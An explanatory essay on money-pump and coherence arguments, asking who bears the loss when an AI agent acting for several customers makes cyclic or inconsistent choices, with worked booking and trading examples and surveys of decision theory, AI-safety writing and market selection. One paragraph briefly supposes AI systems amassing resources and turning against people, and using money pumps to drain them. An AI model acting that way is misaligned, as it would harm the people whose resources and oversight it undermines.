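# Who Bears the Cost When an AI Agent Behaves Inconsistently for Different Principals

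## The money pump and its assumption about who pays

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together leave it with what it had at the start and less money. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence also use them to predict that advanced AI systems will come to have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones are expensive. The agent in the textbook case trades with its own resources, whereas an AI agent that books, buys or negotiates for a customer usually spends the customer's money.

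Suppose a travel company runs a booking agent, and three customers with the same budget and the same instructions use it on the same afternoon. For the first customer, only Hotels A and B have rooms, and the agent books A. For the second it chooses B over C, and for the third C over A. Each booking looks reasonable to the customer who gets it, but no single ranking of the hotels fits all three. Does this inconsistency cost anyone anything, and if so, will the cost lead anyone to make the agent consistent?

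The customers in this case are *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf an AI agent carries out a task. The travel company is the *deployer*, the business that offers a service built on a model, and the *developer* is the company that trains the model and can change it. The hotels are *third parties* because the bookings affect them, although they neither set the task nor supplied the agent. The *model* is the trained system, and it uses the same weights (the numbers that training fixes) for all three customers. It serves each customer in a separate *context*, a continuous session in which it has access to its earlier choices, so it books for the third customer without access to the first two bookings. The inconsistency is *unexplained* because the customers' instructions, interests and circumstances do not account for it, as they would if the third customer had asked for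 a sea view that only C offers.

### The pump with a single agent

Suppose an agent has *cyclic* preferences: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose also that it will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. The agent starts with C. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and $1, and it accepts. The trader then offers A for B and another dollar, and it accepts again. Because it prefers C to A, it pays a third dollar to get C back. The agent now has what it started with but $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

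Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes gave the earliest example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salary gap is $500 and the higher salary when the gap is $1,000, so his preferences form a cycle. The department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to move from associate to full professor. The head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor and offers to arrange that for a further payment. The preferences and the job are Mr. S.'s own, and so is the money he loses.

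Davidson and colleagues also saw that Mr. S.'s choices might not show that his preferences were inconsistent, because he made them at different times and each might reflect a momentary ranking that was sound in itself. They therefore proposed treating preferences as dispositions that characterise a person, a firm or even a country over a period, and particular choices as evidence of those dispositions. If Mr. S. had changed his mind halfway through, they would have withdrawn the charge of irrationality. A model's dispositions do not change in that sense if its weights stay fixed from one customer to the next, though chance and wording can still change its answers.

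An agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can escape the simple pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) explains how by reasoning backwards from the last trade, where the agent would give up A and a dollar for C. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave the agent with C after paying $3, and it would rather stop with B after paying $1. So it accepts the first trade and refuses the second, ending with B, which it prefers to C even after paying the dollar.

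Gustafsson's answer is a pump in which the payment comes first. The trader offers to go away for $1 and leave the agent with C. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a free swap of C for A, and if it refuses again, a free swap of C for B. The agent would accept B at the last offer. Foreseeing this, it would take A at the second offer, since it prefers A to B. At the first offer, the agent is therefore choosing between A and C minus $1. It prefers C to A by more than a dollar, so it pays, even though it could have kept C for free by refusing all three offers.

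The money pump argument supports only a claim about rationality. Gustafsson's main assumption is that it is irrational to pay knowingly, "in some currency you care about", for something one could have kept for free. He says outright that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and his argument does not depend on whether anyone ever meets a trader who would exploit them. But the chance of meeting one matters a great deal for predicting what AI systems will be like.

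### From losing money to becoming consistent

Cycles are one departure from *expected utility theory*. On this theory an agent's preferences fit a function u that gives every outcome o a number, and the agent ranks a gamble X by the sum of P(o) × u(o), the probability of each outcome times its number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can represent preferences in this way exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

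- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any p above zero.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

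*Coherence* here means having preferences of this kind. An agent can lack it and pay for nothing even if its preferences among certain outcomes contain no cycle. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) shows this with a version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss added to decide whether the gamble takes place, so the two preferences together violate independence. Suppose a switch is set to the certain $1 million, and the setting takes effect only if a coin lands tails; heads pays nothing. Before the toss, someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin then lands tails, the same person pays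 another penny to move it back.

The step from such examples to a forecast about machines owes most to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that systems which improve themselves converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the year before, gave the mechanism in brief. Someone exploits a system when it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Competitors gain from finding such weaknesses, and so do rival species in evolution, but both press only on weaknesses that somebody is exploiting already. A system that examines its own design can look for all of them, and will remove those it can afford to remove. Yudkowsky reached a similar place from the observer's side: if people cannot catch a powerful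 AI wasting things it wants, it will look to them like a maximiser of expected utility. Set out as premises, the *coherence argument* runs:

1. An agent that is not coherent will, in some series of choices, give up resources and get nothing for them.
2. The loss is bad by the agent's own values, or weakens it against rivals.
3. A capable agent, or the process that produces it, will respond by removing the inconsistency.
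4. So capable agents will tend towards coherence.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has attacked the first premise. He objects that no theorem shows that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is open to sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms with a way of representing preferences and is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are about losses, but they need further assumptions, and completeness is the weak point. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for example, they neither prefer an apple to an orange nor are indifferent between them, and adding a penny to the apple does not make them prefer it. Such a person might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple. They can avoid this, without acting against any preference, by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

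Gustafsson had considered a similar policy. He replies that the better apple is out of reach by the last choice, so it would not be irrational for the agent to drop the policy then. His reply concerns what rationality requires, but Thornley only has to show that a capable agent may well follow the policy, and he seems to have the stronger case about how machines will behave. However, Thornley's objection does not protect cyclic preferences, which the hotel bookings display, from money pumps. Even if every money pump worked, it would still be unclear who loses the money.

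### Whose loss it is

The second premise depends on the unstated assumption that the agent that chooses is also the agent that loses. Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing it in a footnote, where an imagined critic asks why it should be bad for one person to have a penny instead of another. Yudkowsky answers that the penny can stand for time spent swapping pizza slices in a circle, which nobody else gains. This addresses the worry that the loss is only a transfer, but it still assumes that the time was the agent's to use for other things it wants.

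In another example from the same essay, Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend. He could buy a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million, or train nurses in hygiene for $10,000 and save an expected hundred lives. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he spends $990,000 more than if he had done the reverse and saves 99 fewer people. Robert makes the choice, but the patients bear the loss. The argument still applies to him because Yudkowsky stipulates that he cares only about the number of lives saved. A loss can therefore count against an agent either because the agent owns the resources or because it cares about whoever does. If neither were true of Robert, his waste would give him no reason to change.

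In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts distinguished three ways incoherence could lead to change. The agent may have reason to reform its own preferences, the process that produces the agent (deliberate design or selection for success) may push it toward coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She worked through the first and expected the other two to be similar, but said she had not thought them through. Those two matter most for an agent that spends other people's money, because the first works only as far as the agent cares about the losses. Grace did not think any of these forces was overwhelming, since humans still give the inconsistent answers in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. Bales asks directly about machines in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*.

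In Grace's example, the agent loses its user's money, not its own. An Assistant-Bot arranges a gym membership for its user at $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, including $1 for morning classes that the discount rules out. Grace assumes that the bot wants its user to have money, which gives the bot a reason to reform. She adds in a note that makers and users have much the same incentive if they also prefer money to nothing and can alter the bot.

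A further note gives the example of an AI that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, which is not incoherent. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys the owner one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the pair could have done better, and the owner has reason to reform the AI. The pressure to reform it comes from the mismatch between agent and principal.

This matters for the hotels because an observer can always redescribe the bookings so that they are consistent. Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the options are described specifically enough. For example, the model might value "A for the first customer" more than "A for the third". Grace answers that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, not on whether an observer can find a description that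 makes it look coherent. When there are several principals, the redescription may clear the model of inconsistency, but each customer still has the same hotel and the same bill.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), a companion page to Grace's essay, lists four conditions that must hold before a loss changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to give the problem priority. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, rather than conclude that the loss was fine because every trade was an improvement. And it must be able to change its own preferences. Mr. S. could meet all four conditions by himself, but in the travel company's case they are split among different parties. A customer who overpays bears the loss but sees only one booking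 and cannot change the model's weights. The deployer may have the records of all three bookings and can switch to another model, but it cannot retrain this one unless it is also the developer. The developer can retrain the model but has lost nothing on the rooms.

AI Impacts allows that similar conditions might hold for an outside party with power over the agent, such as its creators, but doubts that coherence would then be a separate motive. The outside party wants the agent's preferences to match its own. If there is one such party and its preferences are consistent, a matching agent will be consistent too. Three customers are three such parties. Each wants a better hotel, and a developer can ensure that all three get one without making the model's choices fit a single ranking.

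## How the loss is divided when the choices are made for different people

An agent that chooses differently for different principals has often done nothing wrong. If Ana likes mountains and Ben likes the sea, a good booking agent sends them to different places and neither loses. A lawyer may argue in one trial that one person committed a murder, and in a later trial that somebody else did. The philosophers Easwaran and Stern use the lawyer as an example in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, saying that the two positions need not agree because they serve different purposes.

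When people rank options differently, their majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three hotels A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies it to the people who rate a language model's answers during training. Three raters are enough to produce a cyclic group preference, which no reward model can reproduce because it gives each answer a single score. So a model that learnt what most people prefer in each pair could choose in a cycle even though none of those people had cyclic preferences.

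If the choices form a cycle even though the principals are alike in every relevant respect, the inconsistency is unexplained, but it may still leave nobody worse off. Whether anyone loses depends on what the options are worth to each principal and what the agent gives up to switch between them.

### Three principals and one dealer

Ana, Ben and Cleo use the same model as their agent, in separate contexts. All three value item A at $10, B at $7 and C at $4. Ana holds B, Ben holds C and Cleo holds A. A dealer with a spare A offers each of them a swap for a $1 fee, and the agent accepts every time, choosing A over B for Ana, B over C for Ben and C over A for Cleo.

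| Principal | Gives up | Receives | Change in value | Fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | B ($7) | A ($10) | +$3 | $1 | +$2 |
| Ben | C ($4) | B ($7) | +$3 | $1 | +$2 |
| Cleo | A ($10) | C ($4) | −$6 | $1 | −$7 |

The dealer gives Ana the spare A, passes her B to Ben, passes Ben's C to Cleo, and receives Cleo's A. The dealer ends with the same stock and $3 more. Together, the principals still hold one A, one B and one C, but they have $3 less. These are the same trades as in the single-agent money pump, except that each principal makes only one of them. The agent loses nothing because it owns none of the goods or money.

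The pooled loss of $3 doesn't show who was hurt. It equals the total fees, because moving goods among people who value them the same doesn't change the goods' total value. Cleo alone lost $7, of which $1 was her fee and $6 was value that went to Ana and Ben, two other customers of the same service. They paid $2 of that in fees to the dealer and came out $4 ahead, so they have no reason to complain.

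Anyone checking Cleo's task could find the fault without knowing about Ana or Ben, because the agent gave up a $10 item and a dollar for a $4 item. If the developer corrects that choice so that the agent prefers A to C, the cycle also disappears and the agent becomes consistent.

Making the agent consistent does not necessarily reduce the loss. A developer who cared only about consistency could break the cycle by reversing any one of the three choices. Suppose the agent now prefers B to A and still prefers B to C and C to A. Its ranking is B, C, A, which is consistent. Ana keeps her B and misses her $2 gain, Ben still gains $2, and Cleo still loses $7. Together the principals lose $5, compared with $3 under the inconsistent agent. Reversing Ben's choice instead also produces a total loss of $5. Only reversing Cleo's choice helps her, and the developer needs to know how she values the items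 to identify that choice as the one to reverse.

The same three swaps can also leave everyone better off. If Cleo values C at $10 and A at $4, her swap leaves her $5 better off, Ana and Ben gain $2 each as before, and the dealer still earns $3. The record of the trades would be the same as in the first case, so telling a money pump from good service requires information about Cleo.

If all three principals are instead indifferent, valuing every item at $7, each swap wastes a dollar. The $3 loss is then split evenly and is visible in every task. Even an agent that consistently ranked A above B and B above C would spend Ana's dollar and Ben's on swaps that gave them nothing. The agent's error is paying for a difference the principal does not care about, which it can do with any ranking.

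If the fee is zero, the dealer makes no profit. With the original values, Ana and Ben gain $3 each and Cleo loses $6, so there is no sure loss for the principals as a group, even though Cleo is worse off. If the principals are also indifferent between the items, nobody loses anything, although the choices are still cyclic. The travel company's three hotel bookings could belong to any of these cases, because we can't tell from the choices alone what the rooms were worth to the guests.

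### Two prices for the same item

In Cleo's case there was one bad task to find. Inconsistency can also cost principals money when every task looks like a success.

Dora wants to sell a concert ticket and will accept $35 or more. Emil wants an identical ticket and will pay up to $65. The model, working for Dora, sells her ticket to a dealer for $40. In another context, working for Emil, it buys a ticket from the same dealer for $60. Each principal does $5 better than their limit, and the dealer keeps $20. If Dora had sold to Emil directly for $50, each would have done $15 better than their limit. Any direct price between $40 and $60 would have left both better off.

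If one person had sold the ticket for $40 and bought it back for $60, they would have lost $20 and ended up with the same ticket, which is a two-step money pump. When the steps are split between Dora and Emil, each of them gains modestly instead, and someone else gains more. Someone reviewing only Dora's session or only Emil's would find no error.

Part of the gap has legitimate causes. Dora and Emil gave different limits, one wants a high price and the other a low one, and the dealer earns some of the money by finding buyers and carrying stock. The inconsistency is unexplained to the extent that the model, with the same information about the market, treated $40 as a fair price in one session and $60 as fair in the other.

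Pressure from the two principals could narrow the gap, but neither has any reason to stop when the prices meet. Dora wants her agent to get more than $40 and Emil wants his to pay less than $60, so if the model bargains harder for both, the prices move towards each other. The dealer breaks even when they are equal. But Dora would be happiest if the agent sold at $60, and Emil if it bought at $40. A model that managed both would be just as inconsistent as before, with the dealer now losing the $20.

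### Who has reason to add up the losses

The $20 matters only to someone who has a stake in both sales. Philosophers have found the same problem with beliefs, in which the equivalent of the money pump is the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss.

Easwaran and Stern discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A husband thinks the chance of rain is 25%, his wife thinks it is 50%, and a bookie makes a bet with each of them. If it rains, the husband pays the bookie $3 and the bookie pays the wife $2. If it stays dry, the wife pays the bookie $2 and the bookie pays the husband $1. The bookie makes a dollar either way, so the couple's joint account is certain to lose a dollar. But neither spouse has accepted a sure loss, since the husband comes out ahead if it stays dry and the wife comes out ahead if it rains.

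Christensen concluded that such bets establish no requirement of rationality, because people may surely disagree about the weather. Rowbottom replied that working couples with a joint account talk to each other before they invest. Easwaran and Stern side mostly with Rowbottom, but think the answer depends on the case. They say a group is under pressure to cohere when its members share something they value and can coordinate. If two congressmen of the same party stake its fortunes on opposite movements of the stock market, they ought to have talked first. But if the law forbids a congressman and his billionaire backer to coordinate strategy, they may undo each other's work without either being irrational. Opponents have no reason to coordinate.

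Although they write about degrees of belief, their condition applies equally well to prices and preferences, since money pumps and Dutch books both depend on somebody adding up separate losses. Ana, Ben and Cleo fail it in two ways, because they share no budget and their sessions cannot exchange information. If they were three departments of one company with one budget, the company would lose the $3, and a purchasing manager with all three records could see the loss and act on it. The sessions would not need to communicate, because the company could put the same price list into the instructions for each one.

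It is harder to show that Dora and Emil meet the condition. Both would gain from a direct sale, but once they are matched they have opposing interests in the price, and an agent that knew both their price limits could favour either of them. The deployer may well be able to coordinate the two sessions, but Dora may not want it to.

### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors choose in cycles

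So far the agent's cyclic choices have been an assumption. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that large language models are bound to make such choices because of how they work. Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The system then either outputs the most probable word, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, or draws a word at random according to those probabilities. When somebody asks the model to choose between two options, its choice is the option whose name this procedure outputs.

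Goldstein supposes that the model's probabilities reflect uncertainty over several complete rankings:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.4 |
| B over C over A | 0.2 |
| C over A over B | 0.2 |
| C over B over A | 0.2 |

The model's probability of choosing A over B is the combined probability of the rankings that place A higher, which is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for B over C and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 for C over A. (One sentence of Goldstein's explanation mistakenly gives the split between A and B as 0.8 to 0.2.) Under greedy selection the model therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, as Condorcet's electorate does, with rankings in place of voters.

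If the system draws its three answers independently at random, this cycle has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 and the reverse cycle has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so one or the other appears 28% of the time. Goldstein nevertheless thinks random drawing makes matters worse, because two rankings are then enough to make the model exploitable. That is right, though the exploitation need not involve a cycle of three. A model that wavers between the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B will never choose C over A, but it may pay to swap C for B and later pay to swap back.

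The argument rests on two assumptions about the probabilities. The first, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the probabilities of different answers must fit together as the meanings of the questions require, so that all three choices draw on the same table. A model could avoid the cycle by choosing between A and B and between B and C, then making its choice between A and C match. Goldstein expects this to make the model worse at predicting text, since the people who wrote the text didn't adjust their choices this way, but he leaves how much worse to further study.

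His second assumption is that the model spreads its probability over several rankings. He thinks training ensures this, because a model predicts varied text better when its predictions vary, and a standard correction penalises extreme ones. This is the weaker of the two assumptions for models that people now use as agents, because developers train them further by rewarding good answers, which can push nearly all the probability onto a single answer. Goldstein mentions this further training but sets it aside as irrelevant.

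Even with both assumptions, greedy selection does not have to produce a cycle. Suppose each option has a fixed score, and the model chooses X over Y with probability e^x / (e^x + e^y), where x and y are the scores. Every ranking then has some probability, but greedy selection always picks the option with the higher score, so its choices cannot form a cycle. Economists call this rule the conditional logit. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), it is exactly the rule a language model follows when it must state its choice in a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. But a model computes its scores afresh for every prompt, and the same paper found that the preferences it recovered could shift with features of the menu that should make no difference. Next-word prediction therefore allows cycles but does not guarantee them, and experiments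 are needed to show how common they are. Goldstein finds it hard to say how widespread the incoherence in models' actions will be, because the models may be uncertain only between rankings that largely agree.

His table seems to describe something real. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices of seven models better than one ranking with noise added. They claim only that the models behave as if they drew on such a mixture. They also point out that a user receives a single sampled response. So Cleo's agent may have given up her A because it drew the ranking C, B, A, which is consistent but the opposite of hers, rather than because it was confused.

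That also suggests that unexplained inconsistency enters through the decisions a principal leaves to the agent. If Cleo had told the agent what each item was worth to her, it would have had little left to decide, but principals seldom give that much detail. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* observes that anyone who delegates a choice also gives authority to the model's own preferences, which the principal may never see.

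### One model and many contexts

Goldstein asks about each pair of options in a fresh session. The argument doesn't carry over to a single session, because there the model predicts each word from text that includes its earlier choices. After picking A over B and B over C, a capable model can treat picking A over C as the only fitting continuation. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the *agent of the model*, whose preferences would have to show in all the model's outputs together, from the *agent of the context*, which exists for one session and may be consistent throughout it. He compares the context agent to a person with cyclic preferences who resolves to stand by earlier choices. He leaves open whether such a person has consistent preferences, or has inconsistent ones and a habit that keeps them in check.

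The distinction between a context agent and the agent of the model matters to principals because it determines which losses the model can avoid by itself. If Ana received the whole series of offers in one session, the agent could notice that it was about to buy back what she had started with. If a dealer spreads the offers over Ana, Ben and Cleo, three context agents each make one choice, so none of them is inconsistent on its own. The cycle appears only when the three choices are taken together, as choices of the agent of the model.

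Consistency within a context also doesn't guarantee that the principal in that context does well. Suppose Cleo's session continues after the first swap, and the agent treats its own choice of C over A as evidence of what she wants. It may then turn down a chance to recover her A and offer her more things like C. These later choices would be consistent with the first, but they would repeat its mistake.

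*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes agents that store information from past interactions outside the model and use it in later decisions. Two agents with the same persona can accumulate different memories, and an agent can keep its history even when the underlying model changes. If a deployer keeps a separate memory for each principal, Cleo's agent can be consistent for Cleo over many sessions while drifting further from Ana's agent. A shared memory would let the agent compare its choices for all principals, but it would also make each principal's information available in sessions for the others.

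Philosophers disagree about where an AI model's mind is, if it has one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds two candidates based on *personas*, the characters a model can adopt. One is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so one conversation could contain several minds. The other is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a persona wherever it appears. The choice of view affects which agent counts as inconsistent, but Cleo is $7 worse off on all of them, because her loss depends only on what she had and what she got.

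Goldstein proposes that if AI systems gained access to large amounts of resources across the economy and turned against people, people could use money pumps to drain those resources, offering the systems the same cycle of choices again and again. This could work against an AI that held the resources for itself, but if the AI were an agent trading from its customers' accounts, the pump would empty those accounts.

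### Losing resources and failing to get what one prefers

An agent that owns nothing cannot lose its own money, but it can still fail to get what it wants. These two failures are easy to confuse because they occur together in the standard examples. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a trader named Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples, and if she likes apples, she also has less of what she wants.

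Robert, the hospital administrator, experiences only the second kind of failure, because the money he wastes is not his own but he cares about the lives it could have saved. An AI agent could be in the same position. Suppose it cares which items people have, but not who has which, and wants as few parcels sent as possible. The swaps for Ana, Ben and Cleo send six parcels and only change which of them has which of the three items. The agent paid neither the fees nor the postage, but by its own standard the outcome is worse than if it had refused every swap.

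A preference of this kind would give an agent some reason to reform, but the reason depends on what the preference is about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* points out that a system is coherent or incoherent only with respect to a specified kind of outcome. An agent that cares only about the principal in front of it has reason to correct Cleo's swap, because Cleo lost by it. It has no reason to make her choices fit Ana's, and it would think it had served both Dora and Emil well in the sale and the purchase. An agent that cares about the total wealth of its principals would also mind the $20 that went to the dealer. An agent that counts the dealer's wealth too has nothing to regret in either case, because Cleo's loss of $7 balances the gains of $2, $2 and $3, and the $20 has only gone to a different person.

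The model may also have no preferences for its choices to frustrate. Grace suggests in a note that "preferences" may be the wrong word for an incoherent creature, which might have only decision criteria, such as "given X and Y, choose X". Such a rule doesn't determine how to choose between X and Z. A model with a separate rule for each kind of request would leave Cleo worse off without failing at any aim of its own, so the reason to change it would have to come from somebody else.

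If the model does care about the total, the simplest remedy for Cleo's swap is to check in each session that the principal values what she receives more than what she gives up and pays. This check prevents every loss in the first example but doesn't change the model's cross-task preferences, so choices made for principals who never said what they valued could still form a cycle. A context agent could run the check but do little more, because it cannot alter the weights and it ends with the session. Goldstein notes that it should not even expect its successor to share its goals, because the successor will lack the earlier exchanges that formed them.

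Checking each sale separately would not recover the $20 that the dealer kept, because each sale passes any test applied to it alone. To recover the money, the model would have to connect Dora's session with Emil's and settle a price between them. An agent that cared only about their combined wealth would not care whether that price was $36 or $64, as long as the sale went through. But Dora would care, and she engaged the model to get her the best price it could.

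## Whether competition removes inconsistency that the agent does not pay for

An agent that spends other people's money may have no reason of its own to become consistent, but others could still make it consistent. The developer could retrain the model, the deployer could switch to a rival's model, and customers could switch to another service. These are forms of *selection pressure*, meaning any process that changes, replaces or reduces the use of agents or models that do worse. Grace set these pressures aside to focus on agents that reform themselves.

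Selection removes a trait only if three conditions hold. First, the candidates must differ in the trait. If every model on sale is equally inconsistent, nobody can switch to a consistent one. Second, candidates with the trait must do worse because of it. Third, the loss must fall on the thing that people decide to keep or drop. If diners blame the waiter for the cook's mistakes, the restaurant will keep replacing waiters instead of the cook, and the food will stay the same.

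### Markets and irrational traders

Economists developed the theory for firms and traders, who lose their own money. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that selection could explain how firms behave even if their owners had no idea what they were doing. Plants grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster. Similarly, firms that happen to make money stay open and the others close. Alchian's test for survival was "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits", in a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023).

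A firm that wastes money on inconsistent decisions will survive as long as it still makes a profit. Competition removes this waste only if competition is so tight that the waste turns a profit into a loss.

In financial markets, the argument is that irrational traders lose money to rational ones until they have none left. It matters to economists because most of their models assume that investors maximise expected utility and hold correct beliefs (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, credits the argument to Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on exchange rates. Blume and Easley (2006), writing about accurate beliefs in *The Market Organism*, call the usual attribution to Friedman incorrect and describe the argument as an old one of the Chicago School.

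The simplest market in *The Market Organism* has two possible states in each period, say rain and dry weather, and a separate security for each that pays out if that state occurs. Every trader consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides the rest between the two securities in proportion to how likely they think each state is. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50%. Fay believes this, but Gus thinks it is 60%. Each wet period multiplies the ratio of Gus's wealth to Fay's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry period multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. In the long run Fay owns nearly everything, and the market prices rain at 50%.

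But Gus can win while being wrong if he is more patient. If he saves 98% of his wealth each period and Fay saves 95%, the ratio of his wealth to hers is also multiplied by 0.98/0.95 each period. A wet period and a dry one together now multiply it by about 1.02, so Fay vanishes instead, and the price of rain settles at Gus's mistaken 60%. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a *survival index*, log β − I, where β is the trader's discount factor (the weight given to the next period relative to this one) and I is the Kullback–Leibler distance, a measure of how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

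Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that only patience and beliefs determine who survives in complete markets, where traders can insure against every possible event. This may not hold in incomplete markets.

We can learn little about coherence from these results, because every trader in them already maximises expected utility. Fay and Gus are both coherent, and differences in their beliefs and rates of saving determine which of them does better in the market. A trader with cyclic preferences who met a money pump would also lose wealth, but the theorems do not show that such traders disappear.

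Irrational traders can also persist while rational ones profit from them. In Zhang's purely theoretical model, each type earns more when the other is common. Rational traders have more wrong prices to exploit when there are many irrational traders, who in turn benefit when many rational traders are keeping prices sensible and are ready to deal. If x is the share of rational traders, they earn a + b(1 − x) − κ_R and the irrational ones earn c + dx − κ_N, where κ_R and κ_N are the costs of each way of trading. With a = c = b = 1, d = 0.6 and rational trading costing 0.4 more, the returns are equal when x = 0.375, and the market settles there from any starting mix. AI could make rational trading cheaper, but irrational traders would vanish only if rational trading cost at least 0.6 less than irrational trading.

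A fund manager invests other people's money, and so is closer to an AI agent's position than Fay or Gus. *Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets* (2018) describes how investors move their funds from traders with low returns to traders with higher ones. Its simulation assumes perfect information and replaces unprofitable traders with new ones that resemble the survivors. Clients can discipline a manager in this way because they see the combined return on all the manager's trades, whereas a travel company's customer sees only one hotel booking.

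### Bales on development effort

According to Bales, the best reason to expect AI systems to avoid money pumps is the amount of work that goes into making them capable. People design and train the systems, keep the ones that perform well and abandon the rest, and better products attract more money. AI may also help to improve AI, for example by generating training data. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should also make systems less exploitable. Bales finds this plausible but doubts that it would make them immune.

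One of Bales's reasons comes from company boards. Many boards decide by majority vote, so a board's preferences can form a cycle even if each director's are consistent, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. Majority voting survives on boards even though companies face intense competition. Bales infers that being exploitable does little harm in practice, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Democracies can also have cyclic preferences, since successive governments may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

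The example shows that boards which could choose in a cycle survive, but not that any board has completed a cycle and survived. It still fits AI agents well, because directors vote on how to spend the shareholders' money rather than their own. If three votes took a company through a cycle at a cost of $3 million, the shareholders would have to connect the three decisions before they could complain.

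Bales then argues that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. It has no value if nobody attacks, and an attacker must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have something suitable to trade. An agent with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of the mineral. Events could take an agent round a cycle without any attacker, but Bales thinks this justifies protection only against sequences that are likely to arise naturally. Immunity to money pumps also would not protect the agent from a fraudster who lies to it or an investor who knows more about the market.

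Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could have put the same effort into something else, such as teaching the system more about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes very many possible states of the world, and a coarser picture that makes the calculation feasible loses detail. Another problem arises when an AI system trains its own successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of those preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers worse.

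Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He thinks development may still push systems towards approximate consistency, mainly in situations they are likely to face where exploitation is a serious risk.

He doesn't separate the principals' losses from the developer's. Doing so mostly strengthens his case, because the developer pays the whole cost of making the model consistent and receives only part of the benefit. But it weakens his case on the problem of the successor, because a human developer does not share the model's cyclic preferences and so loses nothing by replacing them.

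### A developer that adds up the losses

Suppose a developer trains one model to carry out n tasks for different principals. Let cᵢ be the model's choice in task i, and ℓᵢ(cᵢ) the amount that the principal loses by it. Some fraction wᵢ of this loss reaches the developer through refunds, lost customers or damage to its reputation. The developer's total loss is then

L = w₁ℓ₁(c₁) + w₂ℓ₂(c₂) + … + wₙℓₙ(cₙ).

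Each term of L depends on only one choice, so changing c₁ changes L by the same amount whatever the model chose in task 2. Although the developer alone adds up losses over all the tasks, it therefore gains nothing from making the choices agree. Whether cycles disappear depends on what the principals want and notice.

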